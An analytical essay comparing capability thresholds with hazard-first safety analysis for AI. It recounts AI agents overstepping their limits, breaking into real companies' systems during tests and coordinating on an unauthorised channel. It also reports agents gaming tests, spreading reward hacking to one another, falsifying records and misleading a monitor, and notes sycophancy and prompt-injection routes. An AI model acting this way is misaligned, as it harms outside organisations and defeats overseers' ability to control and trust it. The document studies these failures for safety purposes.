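On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday, and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

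The model had gained no dangerous ability. OpenAI trains its chat models partly by rewarding answers that score well on a mix of signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it also included changes to memory and the training data. Each change looked like an improvement by itself, but OpenAI now believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

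For example, suppose an honest answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.95. If approval counts for 10% of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.85 to 0.64. Now suppose two changes to the training each add 15 percentage points to the weight of approval. Either change alone raises the weight to 25%, and the honest answer still wins, by 0.78 to 0.69. Both together raise it to 40%, and the flattering answer wins by 0.74 to 0.70, so a team that tested each change separately would miss the problem.

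Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of mathematics, coding and personality, and safety tests that mostly concerned malicious users but also covered questions about suicide and health. A small group of users tried the model and liked it. OpenAI's own experts also talked to it, and some of them thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. It released the update because of the good results from the tests and the user trial, despite the experts' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

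The narrow scope of the release tests and a poor decision explain most of this failure. Companies can set numerical limits on tendencies as well as abilities, as xAI did for dishonest answers, so OpenAI could have kept its capability thresholds and added a limit on flattery. Starting from capabilities probably still made the problem easier to overlook, because an update that adds no dangerous ability looks minor. OpenAI expected this one to be so subtle that it did not announce it in advance. A hazard list would not have been enough, because OpenAI already knew about the hazard but had not made avoiding it a condition for release.

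Restoring the earlier version did not resolve concerns about how ChatGPT treats vulnerable people. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. Their suit, one of several over the deaths of chatbot users, alleges that GPT-4o encouraged his suicidal thinking over months of conversation. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. He died two weeks before the April update, so if the allegations are right, withdrawing the update could not have fixed the problem.

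Defenders of thresholds can fairly reply that OpenAI designed them for catastrophes and uses other tests for other harms. Those tests have improved. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on a family of models released that July, describes how the company forecasts bad answers before release. It takes past conversations, removes the old model's last reply, has the new model write another, and uses software to label the result. OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the family, would give unacceptable answers about mental health in about 0.02% of replies, down from 0.03% for the previous model.

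If the chat assistant's 20 million users each received five replies a day, a rate of 0.02% would mean 20,000 bad replies daily. The forecast also covers only the new model's next reply in a conversation that the old model has conducted. It could miss a model that becomes more agreeable with every message, which is what the analysts feared in the case of the user who stopped taking his medicine.

### Harm from connections and permissions

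A company can rate a model correctly and still connect it to something it should not be able to reach. In September 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during tests of hacking ability. Each model had to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a machine in a fictional scenario and was told it had no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open. As is normal in such tests, the models were running without the anti-hacking safeguards that Anthropic builds into its released products.

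An outside partner had built all four tests. When Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents, it identified the partner as Irregular, a company that tests AI models for dangerous cyber abilities. OpenAI reported that a configuration error at Irregular had also let OpenAI's models reach the internet.

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had no open internet connection, but they exploited weaknesses in OpenAI's research systems to communicate with one another and reach the internet, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They were working on ExploitGym, a test in which a model must turn known software flaws into working attacks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had joined an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them took part in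 the attack.

They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test was scored. Many had already obtained the answer by cheating, but believed the scoring software would also check how they had got it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores. METR's account has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. Because they had more than a thousand very long transcripts, they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

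The companies had classified the models involved as follows.

| Model | Part in the incidents | Classification at the time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal research model | Its agents led the attack on Hugging Face. | Not designated Critical |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Some of its agents copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. | High in cybersecurity, below Critical |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed, and then entered a security company's database. | No cyber threshold in Anthropic's policy |
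| Claude Opus 4.7 | It attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records. | No cyber threshold |
| Anthropic's internal research model | It broke into outside accounts and stopped when it realised that they were real. | No cyber threshold |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task. | No cyber threshold |

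The entry for OpenAI's internal model follows from the company's September statement that Astra was the first model it had designated Critical. OpenAI (2026) described the internal model as more capable than Sol.

Anthropic at first called its incidents closer to operational failures because the models had kept writing that the internet around them was simulated, but it changed its mind after a closer look. When its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and added clearer signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but kept attacking until the evidence was unmistakable. Opus 4.7 had identified its target as a real company but assumed that it was allowed to attack it. It attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal model's decision to stop was partly luck, since it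 usually continued when the researchers reran it.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had a similar incident without any configuration error. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts that the institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the live internet for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions there. As Anthropic says, closing the connection would have prevented its own four incidents. But an open connection was dangerous only because the models had both the ability and the tendency to attack outside systems.

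Poor execution caused much of the harm at both companies. Anthropic and its partner failed to check that the tests were isolated. At OpenAI, a team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant the team's observations were, and the tests resumed. The information did not reach the people who could have stopped the tests. Analysts look for this kind of problem when they draw a control structure in STPA.

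The choice of which activities to monitor also mattered. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had focused its monitoring on internal use and its largest reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest. Nobody was monitoring the tests that led to the break-in. OpenAI later calculated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. It also found that the model tried to break into infrastructure over 100 times less often when it ran with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT.

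The order of questions also contributed. OpenAI ran these tests to learn which safeguards its models would need after release, and it reduced the safeguards during the tests to see what the models could do at their strongest. This is exactly the capability-first procedure of measuring the model before choosing the protection. But a model that can break into other people's systems can also do so during a test. A team using STPA would have treated "start the test" as a command and asked when it would be unsafe. One answer is "when the model can reach systems outside the test", which the team could write down without knowing the model's capability level.

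Defenders of thresholds can reasonably reply that OpenAI's threshold identified the right danger. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), published the day after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, argued that experts and several cyber benchmarks had already given reason to expect this ability. The UK's AI Security Institute had also described a model that was given an impossible hacking task by mistake and tried to get into the system running the test. OpenAI had placed Sol at the High level, which called for safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use, but it did not extend comparable safeguards to its tests. This defence is less help to Anthropic, whose policy had no cyber threshold.

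### Harm from many agents together

OpenAI's agents influenced one another during the attack. One recognised that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and paused, but it continued after another agent posted "GO" on the message board. Others refused to take part. This single incident is not enough to estimate how often one agent's misbehaviour leads to another's.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured reward hacking in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents received programming problems in which one faulty test rejected correct code. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. The instructions prohibited writing code designed to pass the faulty test, and Vaid counted doing so as cheating.

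When agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in its family, worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents into teams whose members could read a record of one another's earlier submissions. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team's instructions stating that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated when given that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 without it.

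Once the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated. In another experiment Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record for three models:

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

An evaluator who tests a model alone could badly misjudge a team. Suppose 16 agents each independently have a 7% chance of cheating. The evaluator would expect about one cheat, but the chance that at least one agent cheats is 1 − 0.93^16, or 69%. If that cheat is recorded as accepted and 94% of the team then cheats in the next round, there will be 15 cheats. The average over many teams is about 10 cheats per team instead of one.

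Rejecting cheats does not always stop them from spreading. Vaid added an AI reviewer that read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, nearly always one labelled as rejected. A company that judged this reviewer by its error rate would have rated it excellent, even though agents had learned from the rejected code how to pass the faulty test. Keeping rejected cheats out of the shared record might therefore matter as much as catching them.

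Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, but not whether it had been accepted. Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while the rest cheated 2% of the time. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12%. Cheating did not carry over to a second problem in the networks, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. It did carry over within a single conversation, where 70% of agents who had already seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat at a second problem, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty.

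One model, Claude Opus 5.5, resisted in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, and reported the faulty test each time. This result does not extend to every Claude model, since Vaid cites another study in which the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. The experiments also do not measure how often cheating begins in real use, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test.

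Agents can also become more capable by working together. METR found that the agents on OpenAI's message board reached goals that none could have reached alone, often because some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to learn something for the group.

Classifying capabilities first is much of the reason that thresholds and tiers miss harm from groups of agents. Capability levels and compute-based legal tiers each apply to a single model. Companies can test groups, and OpenAI's hardest cyber evaluation already lets a model pursue many lines of work in parallel. But evaluators would have to decide how many agents to include, what each can read and what the instructions say about accepted work. In Vaid's experiments, one sentence raised the rate of cheating from 6% to 44%. Evaluators can choose realistic conditions only after someone has described how the agents will work, and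 a hazard-first team begins with that description.

Cheating on Vaid's programming tests is far from a catastrophe, as a defender of thresholds could point out. But OpenAI names attempts to cheat as a main cause of the break-in at Hugging Face, so the same tendency can do much more damage when the agents are strong hackers.

### Abilities that tests understate

OpenAI published its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July 2026, the day after agents on its own systems set up the message board. The model solved 96.7% of OpenAI's internal hacking exercises, a score well into the High level. To check whether it reached the Critical level, the company ran it for days at a time against widely used software, including web browsers. Sol found credible flaws in well-protected programs but did not produce a complete, working attack by itself.

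Outside testers reached similar conclusions. Irregular reported that Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges involving current software and hardware, including none of the nine hardest. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Sol on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. Sol completed the attack in 7 of 10 attempts, and its predecessor did so in 2 of 10. The institute cautioned that its simulated networks were smaller and simpler than real ones. OpenAI concluded that Sol was High but not Critical.

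Within days, OpenAI's agents had broken into a real company. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that AI safety experts took this as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached the Critical level. The break-in is weaker evidence against Sol's rating than it may seem, because a more capable model led the attack, hundreds of agents pooled their work, and OpenAI defines Critical as requiring success against many well-defended critical systems. But the attack depended on conditions that ordinary tests tend to limit.

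Capability thresholds and tiers can miss the risk that a model becomes more capable after its assessment, without further training, because a user gives it more time or lets it use more effort. On ExploitGym, OpenAI reported Sol's results with limits of two and six hours. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and OpenAI found that agents using exceptionally large amounts of reasoning drove the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI addresses part of this risk by plotting Sol's scores against the effort it used, instead of giving a single number.

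The number of attempts also matters. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 500 chance of finding a way into a system. An evaluator who lets it try 10 times has a 2% chance of seeing it succeed and will probably conclude that it can't. If 1,200 agents try once each, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.998^1200, or 91%. If the agents can share what they find, they can all get in once one of them does.

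Faulty tests can hide ability as well. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and METR found that the agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually received impossible tasks. If all 198 were impossible, a model that solved 350 tasks would score 39% on the whole test but 50% on the tasks that could be solved. The flaw in the test also helped to cause the attack, since impossible tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

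A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently than it would in real use. Anthropic recreated part of the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models always wrote beforehand, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. They might be more careful on the real internet, or they might conclude that it is simulated too, as Mythos 5 did.

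A model that knows it is being tested could also hide an ability on purpose, but these incidents are not evidence of that. OpenAI's agents were trying to raise their scores, although they did tamper with the evidence. METR estimates that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small falsifications by the agents. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's claims about a simulation were convincing.

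Most of these errors are failures of execution, since better measurement would correct many of them. Companies also allow for some underestimation by setting warning levels below the real danger and treating a test result as a minimum. The order of questions affects how much harm an error does, because one low estimate weakens every safeguard that depends on it. Hazard-first teams rely on estimates too, which is why OpenAI's old grades for Codex went out of date. But some of their constraints, such as keeping tests away from other people's systems, apply whatever the estimate is.

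### Domains without a threshold

Companies can only apply the thresholds they have written. Anthropic, for example, had none for cyberattack when it assessed Claude Opus 5 in 2026. It compared the model with its thresholds for automated research and for chemical and biological weapons. It also tested the model's hacking ability, but its policy required no safeguards, whatever the result.

Earlier in the year, Anthropic had limited an even earlier Mythos model to partners working on cyber defence because of its hacking ability, although its policy did not require this. It later released Mythos 5 to the public as Claude Fable 5, which blocks dangerous work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and gave a small number of trusted partners a version without those safeguards. This supports the defenders' argument that a company can handle a risk outside its list of thresholds. But the decision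 depended on the judgement of the people in charge at the time, and outsiders had no written commitment to hold them to.

A law can fill a gap in a company's own framework. OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion under its Preparedness Framework, but its Frontier Governance Framework, written to meet legal requirements, covers harmful manipulation. A persuasion threshold would probably not have caught the over-agreeable GPT-4o update, though, because it measures how well a model can change people's minds, and that update did harm by agreeing with them.

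Defenders of capability thresholds reply that other policies deal with the smaller harms, but this works only if those policies can stop a release. In April 2025 OpenAI's could not always do so, because its tests for problems such as deception and false statements were mostly used to track progress and did not directly block a launch. After withdrawing an update that month, the company committed to treating such problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was its testers' impressions.

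The assessment of GPT-5.6 contains many tests outside the capability thresholds, including some for bias, false statements and accidental deletion of data. On a test in which a model has to finish a job without overwriting a user's changes, Sol avoided overwriting them in 83% of cases, compared with 88% for its predecessor. OpenAI also forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, but judged that the model still met its safety bar in that area. These decisions may have been reasonable, but a worse result on such a test does not trigger a fixed set of safeguards the way reaching the High level in biology does.

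The defenders' argument also depends on a firmer line between catastrophes and other harms than there is. The break-in at Hugging Face did far less harm than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is meant to prevent. Yet OpenAI called it a "warning shot", because agents that work around controls and follow one another's lead could do far more damage as they become more capable. A company that leaves smaller harms to a different team, with different tests and less power to delay a release, may not recognize them as early signs of a larger one.

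Such gaps come from the scope a company chose, and it can usually close them by adding a threshold or test. Companies have tended to do so after the harm has occurred. OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process after it withdrew the GPT-4o update. After Mythos 5 attacked real systems, Anthropic added a hacking exercise to its pre-release tests that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation and reality. It had never run such an exercise before.

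## Risks that hazard lists miss

A team that starts from hazards can look for flattery or an open internet connection without waiting for anyone to set a threshold, but someone on the team has to think of those hazards first. Researchers have tested how well analysts identify hazards for cars, trains and hospitals, and every method they tried missed many hazards.

### What different analysts find in the same system

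In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) divided 21 students in Stuttgart into three teams. The teams analysed the software that controls a train's doors, a car's anti-lock brakes and a device that warns pilots of collisions. Each team used a fault tree on one system, FMEA on another and STPA on the third. They had two hours for each analysis and wrote down the safety requirements they found.

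| Method | Average share of all requirements found | Average share of types of requirement found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA produced the largest share of the requirements, but the methods' shares add up to 100%. Either no two methods produced the same requirement, or Abdulkhaleq and Wagner counted duplicates separately. In both cases, the shares compare the lengths of the lists and don't measure what all three teams overlooked. STPA also took longer, so it produced only about 10% more requirements per minute than FMEA. The comparison is based on just nine lists, written by students with little experience of safety analysis.

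Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) used more experienced analysts in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*. One applied STPA and another applied FMEA to a system that warns a driver of a collision ahead and brakes if the driver does not respond. The STPA analyst listed 22 hazards and the FMEA analyst 21. Eleven of the STPA hazards were missing from the FMEA list, and eight of the FMEA hazards were missing from the STPA list. The merged list contains 30 different hazards, of which the STPA analyst found 73% and the FMEA analyst 63%.

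Sulaman and colleagues concluded that the methods give similar results, although STPA produced more detailed causes. Two of the hazards that only STPA identified came from interactions between components, the kind of problem Leveson designed STPA to find. Neither analyst listed a hazard caused by human error. Sulaman and colleagues suggest that the system involves little human input, but its first function is to warn a driver, who could misread or ignore the warning.

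Only one person used each method, so the differences may come from the people rather than the methods. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared two teams of five at a London service for patients who take warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Both teams had the same mix of pharmacists, administrators and software developers, the same facilitators and the same diagram of the service. One team spent two hours asking "what if" questions about each step and found 61 risks. The other spent six hours on a hospital version of FMEA and found 72. Even counting partial matches, fewer than half of the risks on each list appeared on the other.

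The teams disagreed most about the most serious risks. The FMEA team gave its highest rating to 12 of the risks it wanted to pursue. The other team had no full match for any of the 12 and missed seven entirely, including the risk that a patient does not understand a new dose. Yet nine of the ten participants believed their workshop had identified the most serious hazards.

Teams that use the same method can also disagree. AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, summarises a study in which separate groups applied FMEA to the same process and reached different conclusions about what could fail and how serious each failure would be.

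### Lists compared with real incidents

Two lists can also agree and both be wrong, so it helps to compare them with what happened. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) made this comparison for two hospital teams that had used FMEA to study the use of two antibiotics. Three years of the hospitals' reports included 22 relevant incidents. Thirteen were of kinds that the teams had listed. Of the nine that were not, seven were omitted doses, the most common problem in the reports, and two were prescriptions for the wrong route into the body.

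These incidents happened before the teams met, so Shebl and colleagues did not test whether FMEA can predict accidents. Their test was, if anything, easier than prediction, because the staff might have remembered some of the incidents. The reports also cover only problems that somebody noticed and recorded. Even so, two teams of professionals left out a failure as ordinary as forgetting to give a patient a dose.

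Earlier investigations at the warfarin service had found that the most serious risks arose when patients moved between it and other services, such as their family doctors. Both teams largely missed these risks because their diagram showed only what the warfarin service controlled. The FMEA team discussed whether patients understood their treatment, but set the topic aside because it did not fit the procedure. Neither team mentioned needle injuries, although the clinics took blood. A hospital analysing its email agent could similarly miss risks by leaving out the external clinics and suppliers that the agent writes to.

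There seems to be no comparable test of hazard lists for AI. The closest evidence comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database in which Peter Slattery and colleagues combined published lists of AI risks and sorted the risks into 23 subdomains. In the August 2024 version, the average list covered 34% of the subdomains and the most complete covered 70%. The average makes the lists look worse than they are, because some deliberately cover a single field, such as security. But the combined list contains only risks already published, so even a list that covered all of it could be incomplete. Ziosi and colleagues repeat earlier researchers' warning that such taxonomies can seem more complete than they are.

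### Google's trial of STPA

The best-known evidence for hazard-first work on large software systems comes from Google. Mylius cites a 2021 account of a pilot in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, used STPA to analyze a service's reliability. They found defects, and fixing these defects earlier would likely have prevented at least four major incidents.

That is a good result for less than a year of one engineer's time. It is harder to tell what it shows about coverage, because the incidents had already happened and the engineers may have known where to look. A count of successes also leaves out whatever they overlooked.

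In an article for USENIX, a computing association, Google engineers use a 2021 outage to illustrate the kind of defect that interests them. One of Google's programs reduces the computing resources reserved for services that do not use their full share. It received a usage figure for one critical service that was far too low and calculated a reduction from it. Google had built in a delay of several weeks so that somebody could step in, but nobody received notice of the pending change. The reduction then caused a major outage, even though the program had worked as designed. An STPA analyst would have asked what happens if the usage figure is wrong and how anyone would find out.

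Google's engineers write that later analyses took weeks of work each and found hundreds of scenarios before they led to outages. This is better evidence than the pilot, because the analysts had no past outage to guide them to those scenarios. But estimating coverage would also require a count of the outages that came from scenarios the analysts missed, which the article doesn't give.

The talk *STPA for Program Management* (MIT PSAS, 2025) gives a smaller example from a programme that selects training material on generative AI. Two facilitators and the programme's owner spent about 50 hours on an STPA and described the result as accurate but "not exhaustive". The Google evidence supports much the same description. STPA finds real problems with modest effort, but nobody has shown that it finds nearly all of them.

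### Can anyone list the hazards of a general-purpose model?

Clinics and braking systems at least have a fixed purpose. Some critics of hazard lists argue that listing cannot work for general-purpose AI at all. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A hazard analysis needs a system with clear boundaries and known functions.
2. A general-purpose model has neither.
3. So any list of its hazards will be incomplete.
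4. Nobody can measure how incomplete it is.

FMEA and HAZOP rely on known functions, because analysts begin with what each part is supposed to do. STPA relies on them less, because analysts begin with losses. In all three methods, analysts choose the system's boundaries. Mylius, for example, analysed an AI agent inside a company by treating the whole company as the system and leaving the internet outside. A poorly chosen boundary can hide many risks, as it did at the warfarin service. Choosing one is harder for AI, because companies adapt one another's models and build them into further products. Ziosi and colleagues note that there is no standard way to list all these dependencies, which leaves blind spots where one company's system connects to another's.

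A model by itself has no fixed functions or surroundings, but a hospital's email agent has both, since the hospital decides what it should do and what it can access. The chat assistant with 20 million users falls between the two. Its memory, tools and release process are known, but its users may ask it for almost anything.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* makes the more technical objection that engineers cannot break a neural network into parts and combine their failure rates, as they can with a power grid. The paper compares modelling modern AI to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. Defenders of STPA can answer that they do not need to look inside the model, because they treat it as a single controller and ask which of its possible commands would be unsafe.

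That answer is less convincing when a model changes the system around it. OpenAI's agents set up a message board that no engineer had planned and used it to coordinate an attack. An analyst who had drawn the control structure a week earlier would have left out this channel, which connected more than a thousand agents. The analyst could still have written a constraint against agents using unapproved channels, but someone would have had to monitor for violations because the drawing would no longer be accurate.

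A hazard list for a general-purpose AI system will be incomplete, and its gaps will probably be larger than those in the warfarin service's list. But the warfarin list is incomplete too, and if incompleteness were a good reason to abandon hazard lists, hospitals should also abandon them.

The number of risks missing from hazard lists can be estimated. Potts and colleagues did this with a technique that biologists use to count fish. A biologist catches and marks some fish, returns them to the pond and later catches some more. If 37% of the second catch are marked, the first catch was probably about 37% of the fish in the pond. The FMEA team had found 37% of the other team's risks, with partial matches counted as half. Its own 72 risks would then be 37% of the total, which comes to about 195. With a small statistical correction, Potts and colleagues arrived at 190. The two teams together had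 found about 110, so about 80 risks were on neither list.

This calculation assumes that the teams worked independently and that every risk was equally easy to find. In practice some risks are obvious to everyone, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The method also can't count risks that both teams were bound to miss, such as those outside their shared diagram. The figure of 190 is therefore better read as a rough minimum.

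An AI company could do the same with two teams, but they would have to work independently. If both asked the same language model for ideas, each might list 50 hazards, with 45 in common. The formula would give a total of about 56 (50 × 50 / 45), and the company would think it had missed almost none. The estimate would also no longer apply once the company changed the model.

The argument from generality is a good reason to distrust any claim that a hazard list is complete, so *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* recommends leaving ample room in risk estimates for unforeseen dangers. The hazards already on the list may still be worth preventing.

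### Few losses, many causes

Supporters of STPA also reply that the losses are few and stable even when the uses are many. People will ask a chat assistant for things that nobody foresaw, but the worst outcomes will still be deaths, leaks, large financial losses and a few others. Mylius needed only six losses and 18 hazards for the agent inside an AI company. Google recommends STPA to its engineers for a similar reason: they can define the unsafe states that could lead to an outage instead of trying to think of every action that might trigger one.

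This reply works well near the top of the analysis. A constraint such as "private details must stay inside the service" still applies when users find a new use for the assistant, and software can enforce it without recognising that use.

The number of items grows again at the more detailed levels of the analysis. If a system has 20 commands, an analyst who checks each under STPA's four headings must answer 80 questions. If half of them reveal an unsafe control action, and each of those could happen for five reasons, the analyst has 200 scenarios to trace. "Someone dies" covers many scenarios, but a release manager can't test for it until somebody describes how the death might happen.

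Even a short list of losses can leave something out. The six losses Mylius listed all fell on the AI company, such as stolen code, fines and a damaged reputation. He chose them for a demonstration and noted that a full analysis might add others, such as harm to national security. A list of six losses is much easier to correct than a list of 200 scenarios, if someone outside the company can read it.

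### Abilities that arrive after the analysis

A new model can make a hazard analysis out of date, as later coding models did to OpenAI's grades for Codex. Analysts can redo it for each new version, but they have to know which assumptions about the model to check.

While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI each found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They announced the findings on 5 December 2026 in the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They did not name the algorithms or reveal their methods, and said there was no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

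A well-written hazard list for a hospital would include the hazard that outsiders can read patients' records, whatever the cause. When analysts traced the causes, they would probably list stolen passwords, misdirected emails and hidden instructions, but assume that the encryption was sound. The list would then include the hazard without leading to any safeguard against a failure of the encryption.

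Some organisations had already listed broken encryption as a hazard because they expected quantum computers to break it one day. They had therefore begun to replace their algorithms, and the replacements also protect them from the weaknesses that the AI models found, even though the organisations were wrong about what would threaten their encryption first. This is good evidence for describing hazards as states of a system, such as broken encryption.

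The AI companies faced a different hazard. A test could produce a method of attack that got out before anyone had repaired the systems it threatened. A team could have listed this hazard without knowing any cryptography, by asking when it would be unsafe to start the test or publish the result. It is doubtful that a typical team would have done so, since several companies had failed to isolate their hacking tests only months earlier.

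A cyber capability threshold would have helped indirectly. OpenAI's tests for its cyber thresholds mostly measure whether a model can find flaws in software and break into computer systems. A mathematical weakness is present even in software without mistakes, so a model could be excellent at finding such weaknesses and mediocre at those tests. None of the companies' thresholds covers mathematical ability as such. But OpenAI had designated Astra as Critical in September for its hacking ability, and a stronger successor would probably have needed the same safeguards. Securing a model against theft because it can hack also helps protect its other capabilities. Anthropic has no cyber threshold, so its policy would not have flagged the models for hacking ability.

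Capability-first teams can also miss new abilities, though less often than hazard-first teams. They test each major new model, whereas a hazard-first team has to remember to reopen its analysis. This advantage disappears when nobody thought to test for the new ability.

### Attackers who adapt to the list

Safeguards based on a hazard list work less well against thieves than against accidents, because a thief can search for a route the analysts missed. Suppose there are 100 ways to get records out of the hospital and the analysts have blocked 95 of them. If accidents are equally likely to happen by any of the 100 routes, the safeguards will stop 95% of them. But a thief who tries the routes in random order, without repeating any, will need about 17 attempts on average to find an open one. If the hospital publishes its list, or a former employee talks about it, the thief may need only one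 attempt.

The probabilities in a fault tree mean little when someone is attacking the system, because the attacker can switch to another route. Once the hospital requires staff to approve outgoing emails, the thief might use hidden instructions to make the agent put the records into a calendar invitation instead. A leak through the calendar was unlikely only because email was easier. The hospital can reduce this problem by enforcing the constraint where all the routes meet, for instance by blocking patient data in anything that leaves its network. The thief then has fewer alternatives, but can still attack the program that recognises patient data.

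The AI system can also be the adversary. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* notes that an AI system can discover and exploit ways of failing that its designers did not know about. A model that meets an obstacle during a task may look for a way around it, as OpenAI's agents did when they could not reach the internet directly.

Capability-first teams can just as easily overlook how people adapt to safeguards and rules. If a company's classifiers block questions about dangerous pathogens, an attacker can divide the work into harmless-looking questions or put some of them to a different company's model. Ziosi and colleagues warn that developers may also game the thresholds and definitions in classification schemes to reduce their regulatory burden. For example, a developer could legally avoid a rule by stopping training just below its compute limit.

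### Small harms in many places

Imagine that 5,000 hospitals use the same agent to book appointments, and that it tends to offer later dates to patients who write in poor English. At each hospital, the delays lead to two additional deaths in ten years. A single hospital could not distinguish two additional deaths from chance, and its analysts might reasonably rank the hazard near the bottom of their list. Across all the hospitals, the agent would contribute to 1,000 deaths a year.

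Each hospital's list could be sensible and the total across all 5,000 hospitals would still go unnoticed. Incident reports would not help much. Ziosi and colleagues note that many databases of AI incidents rely on voluntary reports and may favour events that attract public attention, which a delayed appointment usually does not. To find the pattern, the agent's developer or a regulator would have to collect data from all the hospitals and analyse them as one system.

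Harm can build up over time in the same way. Many AI developers judge a new model by how much risk it adds to a baseline, which may be their own previous model or a competitor's. If every release is 5% riskier than the last, each step looks acceptable, but after ten releases the risk is 63% higher. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" problem and note that the companies do not share a baseline. A company could avoid the problem by comparing every release with the same early model.

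Classifying capabilities first makes slow harms even easier to miss. OpenAI, for example, deliberately excludes most of them by requiring that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable. An analyst who lists hazards first can include slow harms, but will seldom see enough deployments to notice them.

### Grave hazards in long lists

An analyst can also list the right hazard but lose track of it among the others. *A Case Study on Improving Intensive Care Unit (ICU) Services Reliability* describes two hospitals that applied FMEA to intensive care. One team listed 378 possible failures and judged 18 unacceptable, while the other listed 184 and judged 42 unacceptable.

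Teams have to rank the hazards on a list to find the few that matter, and their rankings are unreliable. At a British cancer centre, staff scored 34 possible failures in lung radiotherapy for severity, likelihood and how hard they would be to detect. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* found that for half of the failures, at least one of these scores varied by more than five points on a ten-point scale. If one person gives a failure 9 for severity, 2 for likelihood and 3 for detection, its Risk Priority Number, the product of the three scores, is 54. If a colleague gives it 8 for likelihood and the same scores for the other two, the number is 216.

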